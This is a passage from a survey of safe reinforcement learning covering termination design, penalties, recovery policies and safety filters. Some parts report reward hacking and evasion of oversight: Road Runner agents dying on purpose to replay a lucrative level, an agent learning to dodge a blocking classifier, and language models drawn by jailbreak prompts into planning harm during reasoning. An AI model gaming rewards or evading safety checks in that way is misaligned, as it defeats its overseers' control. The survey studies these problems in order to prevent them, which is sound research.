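Here $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violation of that constraint in each recent batch of experience, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint. For example, a torque of 4 newton-metres exceeds a limit of 3 by 1. If $c_i^{\max}$ is 2 and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25, then $\delta = 0.25 \times 1/2 = 0.125$. If the robot breaks several constraints at once, only the one with the highest probability counts.

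The program does not draw a random number to decide whether the episode ends. It multiplies by the probability of surviving, so the value target for a step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$ becomes

$$(1-\delta)\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Suppose the next state has an estimated value of 100 and the discount factor is 0.99. Without the immediate reward, the target is 99 if there is no violation, $0.75 \times 99 = 74.25$ if a violation gives a termination probability of 0.25, and zero if the termination probability is 1.

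This gives the agent a reason to recover. One step at a probability of 0.25 leaves 75% of the later reward, but ten such steps in a row leave less than 6%, so it pays to get back within the limit quickly. Under complete termination, the agent has nothing left to lose after the first violating step, and the learner can't tell a quick recovery from a slow one. (The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If the next state were worth −100, a violation would raise the target from −99 to −74.25.)

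Chane-Sane and colleagues set the maximum probability to 1 for events that should never happen, such as the robot's body or knees hitting something. For most other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so the robot could explore freely at first. The full list had more than 60 terms, some of which concerned gait style rather than safety.

In 2024 experiments, researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground, using four random seeds. It earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their reproduction of an existing constrained algorithm earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Two stricter versions of their method earned no reward: one terminated the episode at any violation, and the other set the maximum termination probability to 1 for every constraint.

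Chane-Sane and colleagues think the version with complete termination failed because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of its 60 limits, so it never receives any reward to learn from. Limited state visitation has little to do with this failure, since terminations in their method do not move the robot. The failure is also consistent with the earlier successes with terminations at a fall, because an untrained robot can stay upright long enough to earn some reward but can hardly satisfy all 60 limits on its first step.

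They then tested the policies on a real robot, on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When they also expressed the walking task as a constraint, success rose to 90.6% and the time over the limit rose to 1.7%. All the training was in simulation, so these figures measure how the finished policies performed, not the harm from learning on a real machine.

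Later work has used the method more widely. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) lists applications to walking with vision and to pushing objects with a mobile arm. *LoComposition* (2026), on energy-efficient walking, also cites an extension of the method to algorithms that learn from a replay buffer, tested on a humanoid with simulated muscles.

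### Tasks with several phases

Scaling by $c_i^{\max}$ lets designers combine limits on torque, speed and force without tuning each one, but it can fail when a task has several phases. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft's body must move during the approach but should stay almost still during the capture.

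Suppose its speed limit is 0.01 metres per second throughout. It approaches at about 0.1 metres per second, which exceeds the limit by 0.09, so $c_i^{\max}$ settles near 0.09. During the capture, a drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 could ruin the grip. But with a maximum termination probability of 0.25, the episode would terminate with a probability of only $0.25 \times 0.01/0.09 \approx 0.03$. The target of 99 in the earlier example would drop to about 96, which gives the agent little reason to hold still.

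Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues split the constraint in two. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 applies only while the arms touch the debris. Each limit has its own scale, so large violations during the approach no longer lower the termination probability for breaking the tight limit. They also raised the maximum termination probability for the tight limit from 0.25 to 0.5. The same drift now gives a termination probability of about 0.5, up from 0.03. With the old maximum, the split alone would have raised it to about 0.25.

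The full design succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. A version with a single constraint succeeded in 23.8%. The constraint's limit switched from loose to tight on contact, but the same scale applied to both phases. This version reached and gripped the debris in every trial but usually failed to bring everything to rest.

The drop is large, but the dilution may not fully explain it. In the single-constraint version, the limit during the approach was already 0.08 metres per second, so a spacecraft moving at 0.1 would exceed it by only 0.02, and by the same arithmetic the dilution should have been much milder than in the example. The 1,000 trials also appear to test only one trained policy per version, which would not show how much the results vary between training runs.

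### Putting the learner back in a safe state

A designer can also move the agent out of danger without sending it back to the start. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, where training wheels or a parent's hands prevent a fall and the child keeps riding. In their method, an automatic teacher has a set of *interventions*. Each one consists of trigger states, where the teacher steps in, and a rule for where to put the agent.

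If the trigger states surround the unsafe states completely, the student can't reach an unsafe state without a rescue, and training involves no violations. The student must also learn to do without the teacher, so the training limits the average number of rescues per episode to $\tau$. Let $\kappa_i$ be the limit on failures that happen despite the teacher, and $\kappa$ the limit on failures in the original task. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a policy which meets both training limits will also be safe on its own if

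$$\tau + \kappa_i \le \kappa.$$

Without the teacher, a student can fail only where the teacher used to rescue it or where the teacher could not help. If a policy needs a rescue in at most 2% of episodes and never fails in the rest, it will fail in at most 2% of episodes once the teacher is gone.

They tested the idea on a harder version of FrozenLake with a 10-by-10 map. Some interventions put the student back where it had been one step earlier, while another sent it to the start. Each student trained for 110,000 steps and then had to manage without help:

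| Intervention during training | Success afterwards | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (a failure ends the episode) | 77% | 3,076 |
| Back to the start, from one cell away from danger | 0% | 0 |
| One step back, from one cell away | 85% | 0 |
| One step back, from two cells away | 83% | 0 |
| Best sequence of interventions | 96% | 0 |

The first two rows show how much the position of the trigger matters. Both conditions end the attempt, but the teacher does so one cell before the danger. This kept the students from ever reaching the goal, because many more cells border a hole than contain one. Moving students back one step solved the exploration problem, but their performance levelled off because they had learned in an environment where they could recover from mistakes, which they could not do in the real task.

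The best sequence started with the forgiving intervention, so that students could find the goal, and then switched to sending them back to the start. Turchetta and colleagues needed 30 students and a total of 3.3 million training steps to find this sequence. That is a lot for a single student, but it may be worthwhile if many students can use the result. In a second task, landing a simulated spacecraft, a sequence optimized for one kind of student also worked for students with noisier sensors or a smaller network. Students of the original kind succeeded in 89.2% of landings, compared with 88.5% without a teacher, and averaged 1.7 failures during training instead of 1,251.

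Those results depend on a teacher that can carry out the rescue. In the landing task, the teacher moves the spacecraft to a safe position and instantly sets its speed to zero, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for a real spacecraft. Where such a rescue isn't possible, a designer could instead train a recovery policy to steer the agent back to safety.

### Starting from the unsafe state

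For some agents, a designer can do the opposite and start episodes in an unsafe state, so that the agent has to practise recovery. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, applied this to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A manipulative prompt can draw such a model into planning a harmful answer, and the model often fails to turn back. The training works as follows:

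1. The model reasons about a prompt, while a separate guard model labels each token as safe or unsafe.
2. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe token. It stores the prompt and the unfinished reasoning in a buffer with limited space, where new entries push out the oldest.
3. The program later gives the model the stored text as a starting state, and the model continues from there.
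4. The model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer to a harmful request is safe, or if it answers a harmless request safely without refusing. Otherwise it earns 0.

The stored mistakes are the model's own and fairly recent, so the model trains on the kind of mistake it currently makes. Earlier methods used fixed examples of unsafe reasoning, which may differ considerably from what the model itself would write.

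Zhang and colleagues trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful. On WildJailbreak, a set of manipulative prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 48.1% of the time before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same algorithm but no stored mistakes, raised this to 70.5%, a method with fixed unsafe examples to 74.9%, and the new method to 91.3%. The new method scored about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and harmless requests. On one test of plainly harmful requests, it scored 85.1% and ordinary reinforcement learning 86.1%, so the benefit for this model came mostly on prompts designed to mislead it.

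Recovery remained difficult when the harmful intent was well hidden. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on attacks that gradually introduce harmful intent into otherwise harmless reasoning. The models gave safe answers 23.5% and 37% of the time. That was far better than the best alternatives, at 3% and 10.5%, but most attacks still succeeded.

The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model can work through a harmful plan in its reasoning and still earn full reward if it abandons the plan before answering. This is acceptable if only the answer can do harm, but not if people or other programs can read and use the reasoning.

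### Conditions that favour each choice

None of these studies compares all the options on the same task, so the following conditions are partly inference:

- An immediate reset makes sense when the agent can't usefully continue, as with a humanoid on the floor, and when it can reach the goal often enough without crossing the hazard. Varied starting positions make it safer to use.
- A small collision budget is worth trying when contact is cheap and the robot can free itself, but the route to the goal runs close to obstacles. The evidence favours a budget of two or three, and it comes almost entirely from simulation.
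- Partial termination suits tasks with many limits that an untrained agent can't avoid breaking, provided that the size of a violation is meaningful. If the phases of the task differ a lot, each phase needs its own scale. A violation that must never happen should still cause a complete termination.
- If a failure would do real damage and some device can reliably prevent it, returning the agent to a nearby safe state keeps both the machine and the experience. The last part of training should then be as unforgiving as the real task.
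- Starting from unsafe states is useful when the agent is likely to get into them in use and must find its own way out. The designer also has to be able to recreate those states cheaply and without harm, which is easy with text or a simulator but rarely possible with a physical machine.

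## Setting rewards and value targets when an episode ends

Ending an episode affects what an agent learns even if the designer attaches no reward or penalty to the ending, because termination removes all later reward from the value target. This acts as a penalty if the later reward would have been positive and as a bonus if it would have been negative. The agent may therefore learn to avoid or cause termination for reasons unrelated to safety.

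### The implicit penalty

Let $r$ be the reward for the current step, $s'$ the next state and $V(s')$ its estimated value. The value target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the step ends in a termination} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A termination therefore changes the target by $-\gamma V(s')$. Suppose a walking robot earns +1 for every step it stays upright, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it never falls, its value is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$ for an ordinary step and 1 for a step that ends in a fall, so falling lowers the target by 99 even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for it.

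Explicit penalties for failure can therefore be small or absent. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists the rewards three simulated robots receive on the step that ends an episode. The cheetah gets a penalty of 1, and the four-legged Go1 gets nothing. The Ant, also four-legged, still gets its usual bonus of 1 for being in a healthy state, minus some penalties for effort and contact.

The implicit penalty also changes during training. A robot that can stay up for only ten more steps has a value of about 9.6, so it loses little by falling now, while a skilled robot loses ten times as much.

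*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* isolates this effect with a simulated lunar lander that started with an existing policy and was trained to stay close to it. An emergency stop could end the episode but carried no penalty, so training should have left the policy unchanged. When each stop was marked as a termination, the lander learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. The proposed remedy is to treat each stop as a truncation and add an explicit penalty of 1, which gives a target of $-1 + \gamma V(s')$ and lets the designer control the size of the penalty.

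This remedy needs a sensible estimate of $V(s')$. If episodes always stop on reaching $s'$, the agent never acts from there, so the learner has no experience to correct its estimate. Time limits rarely cause this problem, because the agent usually passes through similar states earlier in other episodes.

A designer can also remove only part of the later reward, as Chane-Sane and colleagues did with their termination probabilities. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies later reward by $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the total size of the violations at the current step and the designer chooses $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, a violation of 0.3 removes 26% of the later reward and a violation of 3 removes 95%.

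### When ending the episode pays

Designers often subtract a point per step to make an agent finish quickly. Suppose the agent also gets +10 for reaching the goal, which takes 50 steps, and there is no discounting. Reaching the goal gives a return of $-50 + 10 = -40$. Crashing on the first step, with a penalty of 10, gives $-1 - 10 = -11$. The agent learns to crash unless the penalty exceeds 39.

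Even a penalty of 40 may be too low early on, because that calculation assumes the agent can reach the goal. An agent that hasn't found the goal yet can expect only further negative rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever has a value of −100, so crashing immediately is better unless the crash penalty exceeds 99.

Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, faced this problem with a four-legged robot whose rewards were all negative because they measured its deviation from a desired motion. They subtracted 200 whenever the robot fell or lifted its legs above its body. With this penalty, the standard algorithm PPO kept the robot up longer in simulation and did better on the task, whereas without it PPO could get stuck in poor behaviour. At their discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 200 outweighs losing up to about 10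 per step forever.

Terminating an episode can remove one bad solution and create another. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a pendulum that a motor must balance upright. Each policy sets the motor's torque to a constant $\theta$ times the pendulum's angle from upright, so a plot over $\theta$ covers every policy of this kind. The penalty at each step is the squared angle plus the squared torque.

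The best value is about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. A learner can also get stuck at a false optimum near zero, where the pendulum hangs down and the motor does nothing, because the surrounding values are worse. When Hämäläinen and colleagues ended the episode at a tilt of more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees), this false optimum disappeared because the pendulum could no longer hang. But a new one appeared at 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum over, which ends the episode and stops the costs.

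Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest a termination penalty or a *survival bonus*, which is a fixed reward for every step before the end. The bonus favours policies that last longer, whereas if episodes never ended, it would raise the value of all policies equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Their preferred default is to convert each cost $x$ into a reward $e^{-x}$, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent then never gains by ending an episode early, and there is no bonus or penalty to tune. However, learning with these converted rewards was slower in a related test without terminations.

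A survival bonus can also discourage an agent from finishing its task. If the agent earns +1 per step and the goal ends the episode with +10, staying away from the goal forever gives a discounted return of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. In one of Pardo and colleagues' experiments without discounting, a one-legged hopper learned to stay in place and collect its bonus instead of hopping forward.

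*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a car-like robot in tight spaces −100 for a collision, −500 for a crash and +500 for reaching the goal. The per-step reward for movement is never negative, so the robot can't avoid movement penalties by crashing early.

*Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026) sets a crash penalty of 15 to 51, before rescaling, depending on the rocket's speed, tilt and distance from the target. The agent can therefore learn from a bad landing to make a less bad one. But the penalty for leaving the permitted area is always 30, so a rocket heading for the worst crash would receive a smaller penalty if it could leave the area first.

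### Time limits treated as terminations

Treating a time limit as a termination penalizes the agent for a failure that did not happen. Suppose the upright robot trains in episodes of 200 steps and is still standing at step 200. Its value target should be 100, but treating the time limit as a termination makes it 1.

The robot doesn't observe how much time is left, so the same posture gets a target of 1 at the time limit and a high target earlier. If the learner can't tell upright postures apart, the time limit removes future rewards from the target on one visit in 200, and the value estimate settles at $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.995) \approx 67$ instead of 100. The error affects good policies most, because a robot that falls after ten steps never reaches the limit.

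Pardo and colleagues correct this by treating the time limit as a truncation. With this correction, their hopper trained in 200-step episodes and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a grid world, the correction also removed most of the harm from large replay buffers. Without it, these buffers were harmful because they held time-outs from older policies, which had run out of time in different places from the current policy. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports large gains from the correction, especially for two simulated bodies that often reach the time limit.

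The correction does not apply when the time limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this case with two states. In the first, the agent can stay and receive no reward, or jump to the second and receive a reward of 1. The second state is a trap that gives a reward of -1 per step. An agent that knows how much time is left learns to wait and jump at the last moment, which is the best policy if nothing happens after the limit. But if the trap represents damage that would continue, the designer has trained the agent to cause harm just before the deadline.

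Another solution is to let the simulation run past the limit and use the extra rewards only to calculate returns. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the part of the return still missing after $n$ extra steps is at most $r_{\max}\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 extra steps to guarantee an error below 1.

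Current software makes the mistake easier to avoid. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, from the organization that maintains Gymnasium, gives the old and new formulas:

- Old: target = reward + (1 − done) × discount × next value
- New: target = reward + (1 − terminated) × discount × next value

The old "done" signal was 1 for any ending, including a time limit, while "terminated" stays at 0 when only the time limit ends the episode. A program must reset the environment either way, so many programs combine the termination and truncation signals into one. If they then use the combined signal in the value target, they again make the error of treating a time limit as a termination.

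Learners also divide their experience into batches of fixed length, and a batch can end in the middle of an episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for calculating value targets and related quantities, handles this as a third case. The learner includes the value of the next state in the target, as it would after a truncation, but the episode continues. After a truncation, the program must use the last state of the old episode instead of the first state of the new one.

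### Termination bias in imitation learning

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, and some methods infer a reward from those recordings. The designer doesn't write this reward and may not notice whether it is mostly positive or mostly negative. Many implementations also give terminal states a value of zero, regardless of the inferred rewards. The agent then prolongs its episodes if the rewards are mostly positive and cuts them short if they are mostly negative, whatever the expert did.

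*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to expose this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns +1 in the first task, so the agent should keep the episode going, and −1 in the second, so it should end the episode at once.

They tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning, a method that rewards an agent for actions that a classifier can't tell from the expert's. Two of them matched the expert on the first task but did worse than random on the second. The third failed on the first task but succeeded on the second. A researcher who tested only on walking, where a longer episode is usually better, could easily mistake a bias towards long episodes for successful imitation.

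### Agents that use the ending

In the video game Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out a coyote, and loses a life if the coyote catches it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that let the coyote catch them on purpose. Dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second, which takes a long time to master. The agent therefore benefits from the restart itself, unlike the crashing agent in the earlier example, which crashes to stop its penalties. Marking each lost life as a termination should remove this incentive, because the points from the replay would no longer count towards the value of dying.

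Saunders and colleagues instead tried a penalty for dying on the first level that was 15,000 larger than the agent's best possible return, so replaying the level could never make up for it. Even so, the agent's death rate did not appear to fall to zero. They investigated why in Pong, where they had made part of the screen off limits. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. When they stopped training and had the agent always choose its most probable action, it made no forbidden moves. They conclude that the network kept forgetting what it had learned about the penalty. In a third game, Space Invaders, their algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty that large was impossible.

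They also trained a classifier to block the actions that led to a death. An early version worked at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to evade it by running along the top edge of the screen to the corner and waiting there for the coyote. The classifier apparently did not recognize this position as dangerous.

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model that generates an image, checks it and can edit it several times before declaring it done. The original reward penalized stopping on a wrong image by 0.5 and gave no bonus for stopping on a correct one, so stopping broke even only if the model was certain the image was correct. A second version added that bonus and a penalty for editing an image that was already correct, so stopping broke even at 50% confidence. The model then stopped on 112 wrong images, which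 accounted for all but four of its failures, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 79%. The comparison used one random seed, so the three-point drop is less convincing than the pattern of failures.

An agent may also end episodes early because it hasn't found anything better. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates this on a five-by-five grid with a goal worth +10, eight steps away, and pits that end the episode four steps away. Jueng varied the reward for falling into a pit and calculated the best policy for each setting. A pit is the best choice only if its reward exceeds 7.774. At +20, the agent went to a pit in all ten runs, which was the best policy. At +5, it did the same, although from the start the pit was worth only about 4.0 and the goal 6.4. It kept ending its episodes before it could discover the goal, so it needed better exploration rather than the change of reward that the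 +20 case calls for.

### Choosing and testing a penalty

A penalty can be too large as well as too small. In *RLVP* (2026), training with penalties and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run, because doing nothing avoided all penalties. Even with a reward for the goal, a large penalty can make doing nothing the better choice early in training. Suppose a robot reaches a goal worth 10 in 20% of its attempts and crashes in the rest, after about the same number of steps. If standing still earns zero reward, trying is better only if $0.2 \times 10 > 0.8p$, so the penalty $p$ must be below 2.5.

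The following procedure combines these results with the arithmetic above:

1. List every way an episode can end. Mark an ending as a termination only if the agent should ignore whatever would have come next. Record the reason for each ending, as *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents, does with separate labels for finishing, running out of time and getting stuck.
2. Estimate the value of continuing, both for a good policy and for one that never reaches the goal. If either is negative, convert the costs to positive rewards, or set the penalty above the larger loss. In the example with a cost of 1 per step, that means a penalty above 99.
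3. Check that an unskilled agent still gains by trying. If no single penalty satisfies both conditions, start with a lower one and raise it during training, or change the reward per step.
4. Make sure that the algorithm doesn't clip the penalty or rescale it to almost nothing.
5. Train several agents with no penalty, the chosen penalty and twice that amount. If violations become more common as the return rises, the agent is probably seeking the end. If episodes get longer but success does not improve, it may be avoiding the end at the expense of the task.
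6. Change what follows an ending. Run the finished policy well past the time limit, and start some episodes somewhere else after a violation to see whether the agent was after the restart. It also helps to offer a harmless way to change the length of an episode. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a game with buttons that extend play, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to show no tendency towards longer or shorter episodes.
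7. If the agent does seek the end, calculate the best policy in a small version of the task. If that policy also ends the episode early, change the reward. Otherwise, improve the exploration, for example by starting some episodes closer to the goal.

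## Training the task policy behind a separate safety mechanism

A designer can train the task policy on task reward alone, which avoids having to tune a safety penalty. A second mechanism then checks the policy's actions and replaces dangerous ones before they take effect.

With a separate safety mechanism, any standard algorithm could train the task policy, and the same mechanism could be reused for the next task. If replacing an action prevents the violation, the episode can also continue without a reset.

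*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to add a safety mechanism. A designer can treat it as part of the environment, so that the task policy can propose any action and learns from the result, or build it into the policy, which then outputs only safe actions. Training on reward alone relies on the first approach, because the learning algorithm then needs no information about the mechanism.

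### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a learned safety mechanism with two parts. A *safety critic* estimates the probability that an action leads to a violation, and a *recovery policy* takes over when that estimate is too high. The critic learns in the same way as an ordinary value estimate, but from costs instead of rewards. Its target for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

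$$c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

where $c_t$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the result is the probability of a violation at any later point in the episode. With a smaller value, distant violations count for less. For example, if $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ and the recovery policy takes over above an estimate of 0.3, a certain collision six steps away scores 0.26 and triggers nothing, while one five steps away scores 0.33 and does. The two settings together determine how early the recovery policy steps in.

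Training works as follows:

1. Collect examples of violations in advance. For navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in different parts of the map and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. The examples do not have to show any success at the task.
2. Train the safety critic and the recovery policy on these examples.
3. In each state, let the task policy propose an action. Execute it if the estimated risk is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, execute an action from the recovery policy.
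4. Store two records of the step. The task record contains the *proposed* action and the reward, and the safety record contains the *executed* action and the cost.
5. Train the task policy on the task records to maximize reward. Train the critic on the safety records, and train the recovery policy to choose actions that the critic rates as low-risk.

If a violation happens anyway, the episode ends and the environment resets.

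The task record needs the proposed action so that the task policy can learn what follows from proposing it. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward into a wall and the recovery policy backs away instead. If the record showed only "back away", the task policy would learn nothing about proposing "forward" there and could keep proposing it. With the relabelled record, it learns that proposing "forward" in this spot moves the agent backwards and earns no reward. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

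In the 2020 experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that trained one policy for both reward and safety. They used six simulated tasks, including mazes and a task in which an arm had to pull a block out of a group without toppling any. They scored each method by its successes and violations during training:

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

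Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, depending on the task. Its score was 3 times as high on a surgical robot that had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. The robot experiment ran each method three times and compared Recovery RL with only two alternatives, one of which ignored safety.

A higher ratio does not always mean less harm. For example, a method with 99 successes and 4 violations scores 20, while one with 9 successes and no violations scores 10. In these experiments, however, the earlier methods often completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but had many more violations, so the comparison does favour Recovery RL on safety.

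The ratio also leaves out violations in the examples collected beforehand. The block task used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping the advance training made the results much worse, while freezing the critic and recovery policy during task training hurt them less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the agent learned before starting the task. When violations occurred, the recovery policy was usually already in control, so in those cases the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed or came too late.

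### When the two policies interfere

Relabelling suits algorithms that learn from a replay buffer. PPO and similar algorithms instead update the current policy using actions it has just taken, which do not include the recovery policy's actions. *SafeExplorer* therefore leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update but keeps their consequences in the return.

With pretrained recovery policies, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls during training than PPO on the simulated cheetah, 43 times fewer on the Ant and 21 times fewer on the Go1. On the Ant, a version of PPO with relabelled actions had about 52,000 falls, compared with 37,600 for PPO with no recovery policy. The Ant's recovery policy was also the least reliable of the three.

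These reductions drop to factors of 21, 2.0 and 2.8 if the count for a single task includes all the falls from training the recovery policies. Reusing a recovery policy for several training runs would mean fewer of these falls per run.

The two policies can also work against each other. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) trained a critic and a recovery policy before the task began, without any task reward. If an obstacle stood between the robot and its goal, the task policy could drive forward and the recovery policy drive back, repeatedly. This sometimes continued after training had converged. The paper added a bonus for the task policy when it proposed actions similar to the recovery policy's at times of high risk. The average ratio of reward to cost during training was 1.32 without a recovery policy, 2.56 with one, and about 2.67 with the bonus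 as well.

SafeExplorer similarly trains its task policy to copy successful recoveries. On the Ant, this increased reward more than any other component did. Both methods keep a separate safety mechanism, but neither trains the task policy on task reward alone.

### SEVI on a real robot arm

A learned critic is least reliable in situations that its training data hardly cover, and exploration tends to lead the agent into them. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore uses a critic that estimates both the risk of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if either is too high.

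They tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot, while keeping away from parts of a motherboard and not pressing too hard. The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings in which a person steered the arm away from near-failures, and it did not change during task training. The task policy started from 50 successful demonstrations and then learned with a standard algorithm. Each method had three training sessions of three hours each, followed by 50 test attempts per session:

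| Method | Success of the final policy | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| Same task learner, no recovery | 71% | 56 |
| Different learner with a penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery at high risk, ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| Recovery at high risk, SEVI critic | 66% | 32 |
| Recovery at high risk or high uncertainty (SEVI) | 83% | 15 |

Recovery based on risk alone did about as well as a penalty here. The large improvement came only when the critic could also trigger recovery because it lacked data, so separating the two policies was not enough. The benefit was smaller in simulation, where SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30% on a task with stacked blocks and by 13% on one with a nut and a peg, compared with recovery based on an ordinary critic. On the nut task, failures could happen at several stages, and the critic detected only 66% of failing attempts even under familiar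 conditions.

These results matter because they count harm to real equipment during learning. Still, 15 unsafe events in three hours average one every 12 minutes. Shithil and Liu do not claim that their method guarantees zero violations, since both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

### The largest safe set

*Physical AI* divides a safety filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed action, and an intervention, which replaces unsafe ones. *The Safety Filter* by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) is a standard review of such filters. Recovery RL has both parts, but its monitor accepts some estimated risk. A filter that must prevent every failure needs a different kind of check, one that identifies the states from which failure can still be avoided.

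*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the states that the rules allow from those in which the system can be kept safe. A car one metre from a wall has not crashed, but at 100 kilometres per hour it will. The *largest safe set*, written $\Omega^*$, contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For a task with a finite number of states and actions, a designer can find it by elimination:

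1. Start with all states that are not failures.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to keep the agent within the remaining set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

An action is safe in state $s$ if every outcome it could have lies in $\Omega^*$. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of these actions. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a *perfect filter* $\phi$ by two conditions:

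$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every safe action } a.$$

The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The replacement can be any safe action.

### A cart and a pit

A small example shows why the filter has to act early. A cart moves only forward along numbered cells. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or leave it unchanged, and then it moves as many cells as its new speed. A pit begins at cell 10, and the cart cannot jump over it.

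At cell 8 with speed 3, the cart has not failed yet, but even if it brakes to speed 2, it still moves to cell 10. A filter that first intervenes here is too late to prevent failure. The cart can reach this state from cell 5 by keeping a speed of 3 or by accelerating from 2, so the filter must block those actions at cell 5.

In general, a cart that brakes from speed $v$ still covers $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ cells. It is in the largest safe set at cell $x$ if

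$$x + \frac{v(v-1)}{2} \le 9.$$

This gives the highest safe speed on each cell:

| Cells | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 |

At cell 5 with speed 3, braking takes the cart to cell 7 with speed 2, which is safe. Keeping the same speed leads to cell 8 with speed 3, and accelerating leads to cell 9 with speed 4, both of which are unsafe. The perfect filter therefore makes the cart brake whichever action the policy proposes. If the cart is at cell 5 with speed 2, the filter blocks only acceleration.

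A filter that checks only whether the next cell is a pit would let the cart continue from cell 5 to cell 8 at speed 3. A filter that limited the speed to 1 everywhere would prevent every fall but block many safe actions. From a standstill at cell 0, a cart behind the perfect filter can reach cell 9 in five steps, with speeds of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and then stop. With the speed limit, it needs nine steps however well it learns.

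Because the definition requires certainty, it is also sensitive to rare faults. If each attempt to brake fails independently with a probability of one in a thousand, any moving cart could fail to brake many times in a row and reach the pit. The largest safe set then contains only carts that are standing still, and the perfect filter would never let them start. To get a useful filter, the designer has to assume limits on what can go wrong, for example that the brakes never fail twice in a row, and the guarantee holds only if that assumption is true.

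### What the separation theorem assumes

Oh and colleagues prove that a task policy trained behind a perfect filter can eventually do as well as the best policy that never fails. Their result relies on five premises:

1. A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
2. Every training episode starts in the largest safe set. If the cart starts at cell 8 with speed 3, no filter can save it.
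3. The environment is stationary, so the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state. The rule for rewards is also fixed, and rewards are bounded. A floor that becomes slippery during training would violate this premise.
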